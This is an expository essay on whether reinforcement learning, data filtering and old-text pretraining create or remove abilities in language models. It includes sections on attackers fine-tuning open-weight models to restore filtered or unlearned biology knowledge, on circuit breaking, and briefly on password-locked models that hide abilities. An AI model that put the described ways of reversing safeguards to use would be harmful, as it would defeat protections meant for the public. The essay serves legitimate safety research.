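AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, learned to play Go well without training on any human games. It was given the rules and played against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and its neural network then learned to predict both the moves the search favored and the eventual winner. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), call it probably the most famous example of a model that started from scratch and ended up beating human experts.

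Go suits this method unusually well because even two players who move at random will finish a game and one will win, so the program gets useful scores from the start. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning for language models therefore depends on pretraining to make sensible attempts likely.

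DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in 2025, shows how much a pretrained model's reasoning can improve without worked examples. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, which had only been pretrained, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on written solutions. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this training brought out sophisticated reasoning, including moments when the model spontaneously reconsidered its work.

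The reconsidering may not have been new. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace it to the base models, and they print an example from Qwen2.5 before any reinforcement learning. Asked how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, the model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and starts again. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, so training as a whole can include worked examples even when the later training does not.

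### One attempt and many

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers compare a model before and after it using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. An evaluator who let the model try only once would nearly always conclude that it could not solve the problem.

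If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even in hundreds of attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows, which is what Yue and colleagues found. The table gives the percentage of problems that their model solved in one attempt and in 256. The new problems come from the same collection as the training problems, and MATH500 is a separate, easier test.

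| Rounds of training | Training problems: 1 | 256 | New problems: 1 | 256 | MATH500: 1 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than quadrupled the model's first-attempt success rate on the training problems and nearly tripled it on the new ones. With 256 attempts, however, the base model was slightly ahead on all three sets. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern with other models, on programming tasks and on problems with images. On a test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Most of the differences in the table are small, so it is stronger evidence that training failed to expand the set of problems the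 model could solve than that training shrank it.

The results on individual problems are similar. In a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 over many attempts and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, since the checking program looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. However, the solution about the town's residents, which they present as correct, reaches the right answer, 73, only because two addition errors cancel. The model adds the owners up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and the deductions to 805 instead of 905.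 The programming results are harder to dismiss, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

By contrast, fine-tuning a small model on solutions from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, raised its score well above the base model's at every number of attempts. The model expanded the range of problems it could solve by learning from outside examples but not from its own attempts, as one would expect if a model could not exceed its training data.

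### When a rare success counts as an ability

A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. If its chance of writing a particular solution is one in a million per attempt, 256 attempts will produce it about 0.03% of the time. Even if the model already had the ability in this sense, nobody could have used it or found it by testing.

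*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities by improving a model's performance on the individual steps of a task. When a task has many steps, making each one more reliable can greatly raise the chance of finishing. The trained model may then solve a problem that the base model would not have solved in any practical number of attempts.

This argument depends on the model already being able to combine the steps. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can also learn to do this through reinforcement learning. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of characters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so that "aabb" becomes "ab", and another puts quotation marks around each letter. To teach a Llama model with eight billion weights what each function does, they fine-tuned it on its own correct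 solutions, with the definitions removed from the prompts.

In a second stage, the researchers trained copies of this model in different ways, without showing the definitions again. When training on combinations, they used only some of the functions and kept the rest for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had to apply several of the held-out functions in turn.

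| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions with two functions | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64 | 27 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, although its training never went beyond two. Neither practice on single functions nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs produced this ability. Without reinforcement learning on pairs, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination. That error disappeared with the training, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes about what a single function does.

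Repeated attempts did not close the gap on the harder problems. On problems with five functions, a model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as in the work of Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparisons used problems the base models could already solve, so there was little need for training to produce anything new. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the trained model in the mathematics competition solved none of the seven problems its base model had missed. Its training may not have rewarded the skills those problems required.

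The new skill also helped in Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example using 3, 5 and 2 to make 16. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the string training but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

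These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a usable ability that its examples did not show. They provide less evidence about ideas missing from training altogether. Llama's pretraining almost certainly included code in which one function takes the result of another, so the model had to learn to apply a familiar idea to unfamiliar functions.

### Why some models never learn to combine

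Other researchers have failed to produce the same effect. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and most of the models could use each skill alone but could not solve problems that required two together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new solution strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system that wraps around like a clock. When the model had first seen worked two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

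The model's initial success rate may explain the difference, since rare successes also held back the password-locked models in mathematics. A model that solves 15% of its training problems will succeed at least once in 73% of groups of eight attempts, while one that solves 0.1% will do so in fewer than 1% of groups. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas *Select and Improve* began its reinforcement learning with three to five parts.

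*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with another set of string functions. On problems with four steps, a model trained directly by reinforcement learning stayed below 3%. A model first fine-tuned on combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with at most half as much training text as the direct method. When the problems included only functions that keep the string's length, the model reached 48% after fine-tuning and 61% after reinforcement learning.

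The same shortage of successes could explain why Yue and colleagues' models stopped solving some problems. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of rounds. The rare solution then earns no reward, while training on other problems keeps changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found, in a study with 3,000 prompts, that models trained with GRPO stopped solving such problems. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them preserved the rare solutions.

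Once a model has begun to combine steps, it can handle problems beyond those it trained on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown by reinforcement learning alone could handle problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as calculations with an unfamiliar structure. They remained weak when most of the calculation was in the later part of an expression, as in 20 − (6 × (5 − 3)).

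Absence from the training documents therefore still matters, because pretraining determines which attempts a model is likely to make. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model has had no exposure to a field. But a developer does not have to overcome this by supplying examples of the finished skill. Training on an easier version of the task may be enough if the model sometimes succeeds at it. An evaluator judging whether reinforcement learning could give a model a skill would learn more from its success rate on simple versions of the task than from a search of its training documents.

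### Open problems in mathematics

A system can also generate and test attempts during use, while its weights stay fixed. Open mathematical problems are a good test of such a search because a model cannot copy a solution that nobody has published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or promoted. Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, chose the ones he judged most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal.

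A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model could run programs and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but it had no internet access or human help.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of Astra's solutions cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16. Because the researchers did not yet know Astra's prices, they let it spend more than they intended. To correct for this, they later excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

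In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, so the two successes are not the limit of what it can do. These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The table lists the five problems by their numbers on Bloom's website and shows how often Astra solved each one.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
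|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

An evaluator who tried problem 548 or 571 only once would probably have recorded a failure. Requiring a formal proof can also hide a success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved. The written proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. But Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any, so its failures were not just bad luck on a first try.

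People and AI systems have solved more of the problems since then. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI's page for the test, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. Results from outside the test were not limited to its fixed budget, so they show that a solution could be found but not how often a model would find one.

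Two checks make it unlikely that the models copied their answers. Bloom knew of no solution to any of the problems in August 2026, and most had received a lot of attention, so an overlooked solution is less likely than for an obscure problem. Epoch also compared dates and found that, as of 29 October, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, before any of the 68 was solved. However, a cutoff date doesn't cover the attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Lean can score an attempt at an open problem, so a developer could in principle train a model on these conjectures. Any solution found that way would still have come from a model's own search rather than from a human text.

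### New proofs from known methods

An unpublished solution can consist entirely of published methods. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that a small change to a known method, which everyone had missed, may solve even a famous problem. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't measure how original the proof is.

Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to illustrate this. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. A tree is a connected graph without loops. According to the conjecture, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, for any k no larger than n. For example, a graph with 100 points and 401 lines contains every tree with 10 points.

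The proof counts the same things in two ways:

1. Put the points in some order, and pick a later point that a line joins to the first one. If the graph has m lines, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this, counting all possible orders.
2. Suppose that the graph does not contain a certain tree with k points. An argument that builds up the tree step by step shows that the number of ways is then at most (k − 2)n!.
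3. Together these give 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.
4. A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree.

The training data could have contained every technique used in the proof without containing the proof itself. Counting in two ways and building up an argument step by step are standard techniques, found in any large collection of mathematical text. The difficult part was finding what to count, which mathematicians had not managed to do in more than sixty years.

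Two of the other solutions contradicted what Erdős expected. In problem 74, he and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph exists no matter how strict a condition it has to meet, but Astra proved that none exists when the condition is strict enough. Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The model would have been wrong both times if it had repeated the view in the literature, although its arguments may still rely on known techniques. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

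## Removing a subject on purpose: experiments with filtered data

The best evidence that absence limits ability comes from comparing a model trained from scratch without a chosen subject to one trained on the unfiltered data. If the filtered model fails on that subject but does equally well on others, the missing data are the likely cause. Researchers can then train the filtered model on the missing subject and measure how much material it needs to gain the ability.

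### Filtering in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to remove biology that someone could misuse. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. A developer cannot enforce an output filter on a copy that runs on someone else's computer, and the new owner can train the model to stop refusing requests. The researchers used the facts covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

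Their full filter worked in three stages:

1. A language model listed specialist terms from scientific papers on the subject. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the documents used in pretraining.
3. A smaller language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated the probability that each one concerned the subject. The program removed those above a threshold.

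The researchers combined these stages in different ways. The strong filter skipped the third stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. It also removed 9.4% of the documents in the final training phase, which contained more scientific text. The weak filter worked the same way in pretraining but used all three stages in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

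Both filters removed a lot of unrelated text. On a labelled test set, the word search caught 98% of the documents about the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Another version used all three stages throughout and removed only documents that the classifier gave a probability above 50%. It removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the word search alone.

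O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They gave the filtered models slightly more than one pass through their smaller datasets to reach that total.

### Tests against guessing

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Random guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the answers without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

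They also made a version in which the model is never shown the four options together, so it can't compare them and eliminate the odd ones. For each of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both versions and on four tests of other abilities.

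| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown together | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| Continuing everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

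When the options were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their other abilities changed little, apart from a gain on LAMBADA with the weak filter and a loss of 1.7 points on MMLU with the strong filter. General damage to the models therefore cannot explain the drop on WMDP-Bio.

Filtering might also have removed practice at answering multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more documents in that format, after removing any that contained terms from the list. Both models gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

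How much knowledge the filter prevented is a separate matter. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, its expected score is

s + (1 − s)/4

By this rough measure, the unfiltered model's score of 36.3% means it knew about 15% of the answers. The researchers had trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep a small model from acquiring a modest amount of specialist knowledge. But a much larger model would learn far more of the subject without filtering, and might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

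### Retraining the filtered models

An attacker who has the weights can try to teach the model what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their models on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's developers had collected on the subject, including papers behind the test questions. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, adjusting all the weights in two runs and adding small adapters in the other two.

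The filtered models resisted this training throughout. According to O'Brien and colleagues, they withstood more than ten times as much of it as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. The result is striking because the attacker had unusually relevant material.

The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as much text as the original training and taking 17 hours on two graphics processors. Someone who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say nobody knows how the effort of assembling a truly dangerous dataset relates to the effect of training on it.

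The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about the subject to the final training phase. This did not help much, and the filtered models' test scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became familiar enough with the subject's language to use clues in the questions. A small rise in a model's score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that it has gained the missing knowledge.

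### Missing information in the prompt

The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper about the subject. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, as one would expect from the argument in *UnUnlearning*.

This was an easy test of the models' ability to use documents, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It does not show that the filtered models could use a long technical manual to carry out a difficult task. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the same search tool could read the material directly, so the model might add little.

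They found that circuit breaking could block this use of the prompt. Circuit breaking is additional training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject and is meant to leave everything else intact. Filtered models with this protection resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. But no model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

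Filtering also seems to work less well on dispositions than on facts. Two other groups had removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts. In the revised version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) speculate that a model can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge, whereas it has to learn a scientific fact from a small number of documents. This fits the distinction between facts and dispositions in "The claim and the terms needed to test it".

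### Filtering individual tokens

Dropping whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject, because a document about something else may contain a few sentences on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while preserving biology, which is hard because the two subjects overlap.

A classifier used the text on both sides of each token to estimate whether the token belonged to a medical passage. The researchers then either masked or removed the medical tokens. Masking lets the model read these tokens but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking preserves the context of the surrounding sentences, but the model may learn something about the medical words by reading them.

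Filtering individual tokens can work better than dropping whole documents because many documents mix medical and non-medical text. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A separate document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Dropping those documents would discard much useful text and still leave many medical passages in the others.

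In models with 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford varied how much of the data each filtering method removed. When the methods worsened the prediction of medical text equally, filtering tokens worsened the prediction of biology text less. The largest models trained with token filtering still did slightly worse on biology questions, but the researchers saw no loss in other sciences or the humanities. More aggressive filters reduced performance in all subjects.

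After token filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their written answers to health questions were correct roughly a tenth to a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with token removal answered that a cold is "a lack of heat". It had learned that "cold" means low temperature and used that meaning in place of the missing medical one.

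The timing and accuracy of the filter also mattered. Starting to filter 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. When the researchers added mistakes to an accurate classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate weakened the filter considerably. An inaccurate classifier could still remove most of the subject if it filtered very aggressively, but the model then needed more computation to recover its other abilities.

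### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss, or prediction error, on medical text against the computation used to train them. Both axes are logarithmic.
2. Train a filtered model using an amount of computation C_f, and measure its loss on the same text.
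3. Find the amount of computation C_b at which the unfiltered curve reaches that loss.
4. Divide C_f by C_b. (The paper's appendix prints this ratio upside down.)

Suppose unfiltered models reach a loss of 4 with one unit of computation and 3 with 100 units. A filtered model that uses 10,000 units reaches a loss of about 3.46, which is halfway between 4 and 3 on logarithmic axes. An unfiltered model would need about 10 units to match it, so the slowdown is 10,000/10, or 1,000.

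For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold when tokens were removed and about 30-fold when whole documents were removed. The larger figure is probably less exact than it looks, because it appears to require extending the unfiltered curve below its smallest model. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size. Their main series ran from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, a factor of about 30, so computation varied by a factor of about 900, well short of 7,000.

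The slowdown grew with model size, and Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective at larger scales. They are comparing filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller filtered ones, although they improved more slowly than unfiltered models did. If models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a filtered model could still reach that level with enough computation, even as it falls further behind an unfiltered one.

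Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through the filter or from examples in a prompt. The translation experiments with PaLM lend some support to this concern, because the larger model depended much less on the translation examples than the smaller one. Rathi and Radford's experiments cannot settle this, since their largest models were far smaller than current leading systems.

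### Knowledge localization as an answer to imperfect labels

A filter has to keep or discard each piece of text, even when its classifier is unsure. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoided this choice by training on all the text and directing what the model learned about one subject into a small part of the network. They could then delete that part. Their version of the method, called selective gradient masking, works as follows:

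1. Before training, the researchers reserve a few components in every layer for the subject. In their larger experiment these were one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model trains on text that the classifier confidently assigns to the subject, it uses the whole network to make predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
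3. When the model trains on text that is confidently about something else, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network thus learns to work without them.
4. When the classifier is unsure, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.
5. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

By the time the model meets an unlabelled passage about the subject in the fourth step, the reserved weights may already contain much of what helps to predict it. The passage then mostly changes those weights instead of spreading the subject through the whole network. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how strongly different texts would change each part of a trained model.

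They tested the method's tolerance for errors by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

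965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in ordinary training, which is 100% leakage by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging for the method, but the range is too small to predict leakage in a model a thousand times larger.

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared localization with a filter that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, localization left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Localization needed 5–6% more computation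 to reach the same general performance.

The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or complete tasks. Shilov and colleagues expect that a localized model could still use the missing information if the prompt supplied it, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could.

### Retraining after filtering and after unlearning

A little training may be enough to restore a subject that an unlearning method has merely suppressed, whereas a model that never learned the subject has to be taught it. Shilov and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, tested this difference using RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject while trying to preserve the rest.

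They fine-tuned each model on the missing subject until it predicted that subject as well as the original unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took, as a multiple of the amount needed after RMU.

| Experiment | Protection | Text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million weights | Drop biology articles | 6.5 |
| | Also drop related subjects | 7 |
| | Localization | 7 |
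| Medicine, 1.8 billion weights | Drop medical documents | 1.5 |
| | Mask medical tokens | 3 |
| | Remove medical tokens | 13 |

Every form of filtering was harder to undo than unlearning, but how much harder varied widely. Dropping documents was much harder to undo than unlearning in the biology experiment, but only slightly harder in the medical experiment. The experiments used different models, data and subjects, so the table does not show why. Part of the reason may be that many medical passages remained in other documents after the medical documents were removed.

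In the biology experiment, RMU took 13 million tokens of biology text to reverse, while localization and the strict filter each took 92 million. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training data, or about 137 million tokens. The attacker therefore needed about two-thirds of that amount to reverse localization or the strict filter, compared with about a tenth to reverse unlearning with RMU. The filtered model's figure is close to what one would expect if it had to learn most of the subject again.

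How badly a model fails at first is a poor guide to how long the protection will last. In the medical experiment, the model treated with RMU began with about three times the loss of the model trained with token removal, but its loss fell steeply within a few steps of retraining. Similarly, a single example often restored most of a hidden ability in the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues.

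Unlearning can fail even when nobody is trying to reverse it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed biology, the protection from circuit breaking quickly disappeared, because ordinary text can disturb a mechanism that suppresses knowledge. The filtered models' scores on the subject did not change, since the text did not contain the specialist facts they lacked.

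In the medical experiment, the advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size. But as models grew, undoing either protection took a smaller share of the computation spent on pretraining. An attacker who takes over a large filtered model benefits from everything else the developer has taught it.

### Cases in which little data was enough

A model can gain some missing abilities from much less material than a large scientific library. Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that an image model trained without art could learn an artistic style from a few examples. A few pictures cannot teach a model to draw faces, trees and buildings from scratch, so it must have learned most of what it needed from its other training. The examples only had to show how the new style differs from pictures the model could already produce.

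Genome models, which learn to predict genetic sequences much as language models do text, are an intermediate case. Some developers have left classes of sequences out of the training data for safety reasons, and researchers have reported that fine-tuning partly restored the missing ability. The remaining sequences may have taught the model general patterns that also apply to the missing ones, but the model would have to learn other features from new data.

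Rathi and Radford recall a similar example from GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. It could produce some basic French when prompted. Its data contained occasional French phrases inside English text. The resemblance between the two languages may have helped, as it may have in the translation experiments with PaLM.

### Facts compared with nearby skills

These cases suggest the hypothesis that a large body of specific facts is harder to restore than a skill close to those the model has kept, which would be because more information is missing. An example that picks out one of 1,024 familiar styles supplies only 10 bits, as with the ciphers in "Prompts, examples and tools at the time of use". A model that lacks 10,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers, needs 100,000 bits from its training data, because learning one fact doesn't help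 it infer the others.

*Deep Ignorance* partially tests this idea within the same models. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations to produce correct answers to 32 practice questions, then applied the same adjustment to other questions. This was surprisingly effective when the models saw the options together, but it failed when the options were scored separately. Thirty-two questions cannot contain hundreds of unrelated facts, but they can be enough to bring out a general method for choosing among options, so the attack may have improved the models' test-taking without filling the gap in their knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

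In their medical experiment, Rathi and Radford kept biology, a closely related subject, in the training data. Restoring the model's predictions of medical text after token removal still took 13 times as much data as reversing RMU. Knowing a closely related subject is therefore not enough for a model to relearn the missing one from little data. Medicine contains many names, symptoms and treatments that can't be worked out from a general understanding of biology, and learning these may account for much of the data needed.

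The comparison between biology and art is weaker evidence, because the experiments differ in almost every way. An image can resemble a style without matching any particular painting, whereas a factual answer is usually right or wrong. The models learned from different kinds of data through different training methods. A demanding test might show that a few examples restore only the most visible features of artistic skill.

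For a direct test, researchers could remove two subjects from the same pretraining data, one consisting mostly of unrelated facts and the other a skill similar to others still in the data. They would need to remove about the same amount of text for each, and the unfiltered model would need to perform about equally well on both. They could then retrain the filtered model on part of each subject and test it on the rest.

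Training on 20% of a set of unrelated facts should leave the other 80% unknown. If the model learned that 20% perfectly and guessed among four answers for the rest, it would score 20% + 80%/4 = 40% overall and 25% on the facts it had not seen. For a nearby skill, training on 20% of the cases should greatly improve performance on the rest. If accuracy on the unseen facts improved just as quickly, either the hypothesis would be wrong or the supposedly unrelated facts would share a structure the model could learn.

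## Models trained only on old text

Deciding what to exclude is much simpler with a cutoff date than with a filter for medicine or biology, which has to judge each passage separately. Training data from before 1931 cannot contain instructions for programming in Python, which first appeared in 1991, because nobody had yet built an electronic computer. The date excludes textbooks as well as the exercises, forum discussions and passing mentions that a filter would miss.

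Training data that predates a field may still contain the ideas it developed from. Ada Lovelace published a step-by-step program for Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine in 1843, and text from before 1931 also covers ciphers, algebra and symbolic logic. Testing a model on the newer field therefore measures whether it can work from these older subjects to the new one.

Developers who want a model without later knowledge have to train it from scratch on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

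### talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents talkie, one of the largest models of this kind. The model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

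On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that require knowledge from after 1930, the gap roughly halved. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

Poor text quality probably explains part of the remaining gap. The developers had to convert every document from a printed page to digital text, and conventional software for this makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

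Modern wording can also put a model trained on old text at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions about everyday situations in the prose style of the 1800s. Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, but rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for their own model, TypewriterLM. The rewording made no significant difference to talkie's accuracy.

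Yakura and colleagues point out that every available model differs from a historical one in more than its cutoff date. This is true of talkie's twin, so when talkie does worse than its twin at something, the subject's absence from talkie's training data is only one possible reason.

### Writing Python from examples in the prompt

Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of old-text and web-trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model must write the rest. The prompt also contained other, randomly chosen Python functions so that the model could learn the language in context. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct (pass@100).

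The old-text models did far worse than their web-trained counterparts but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. If a is 0 and z is 25, the two directions are

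encoded letter = (original letter + 5) mod 26

original letter = (encoded letter − 5) mod 26

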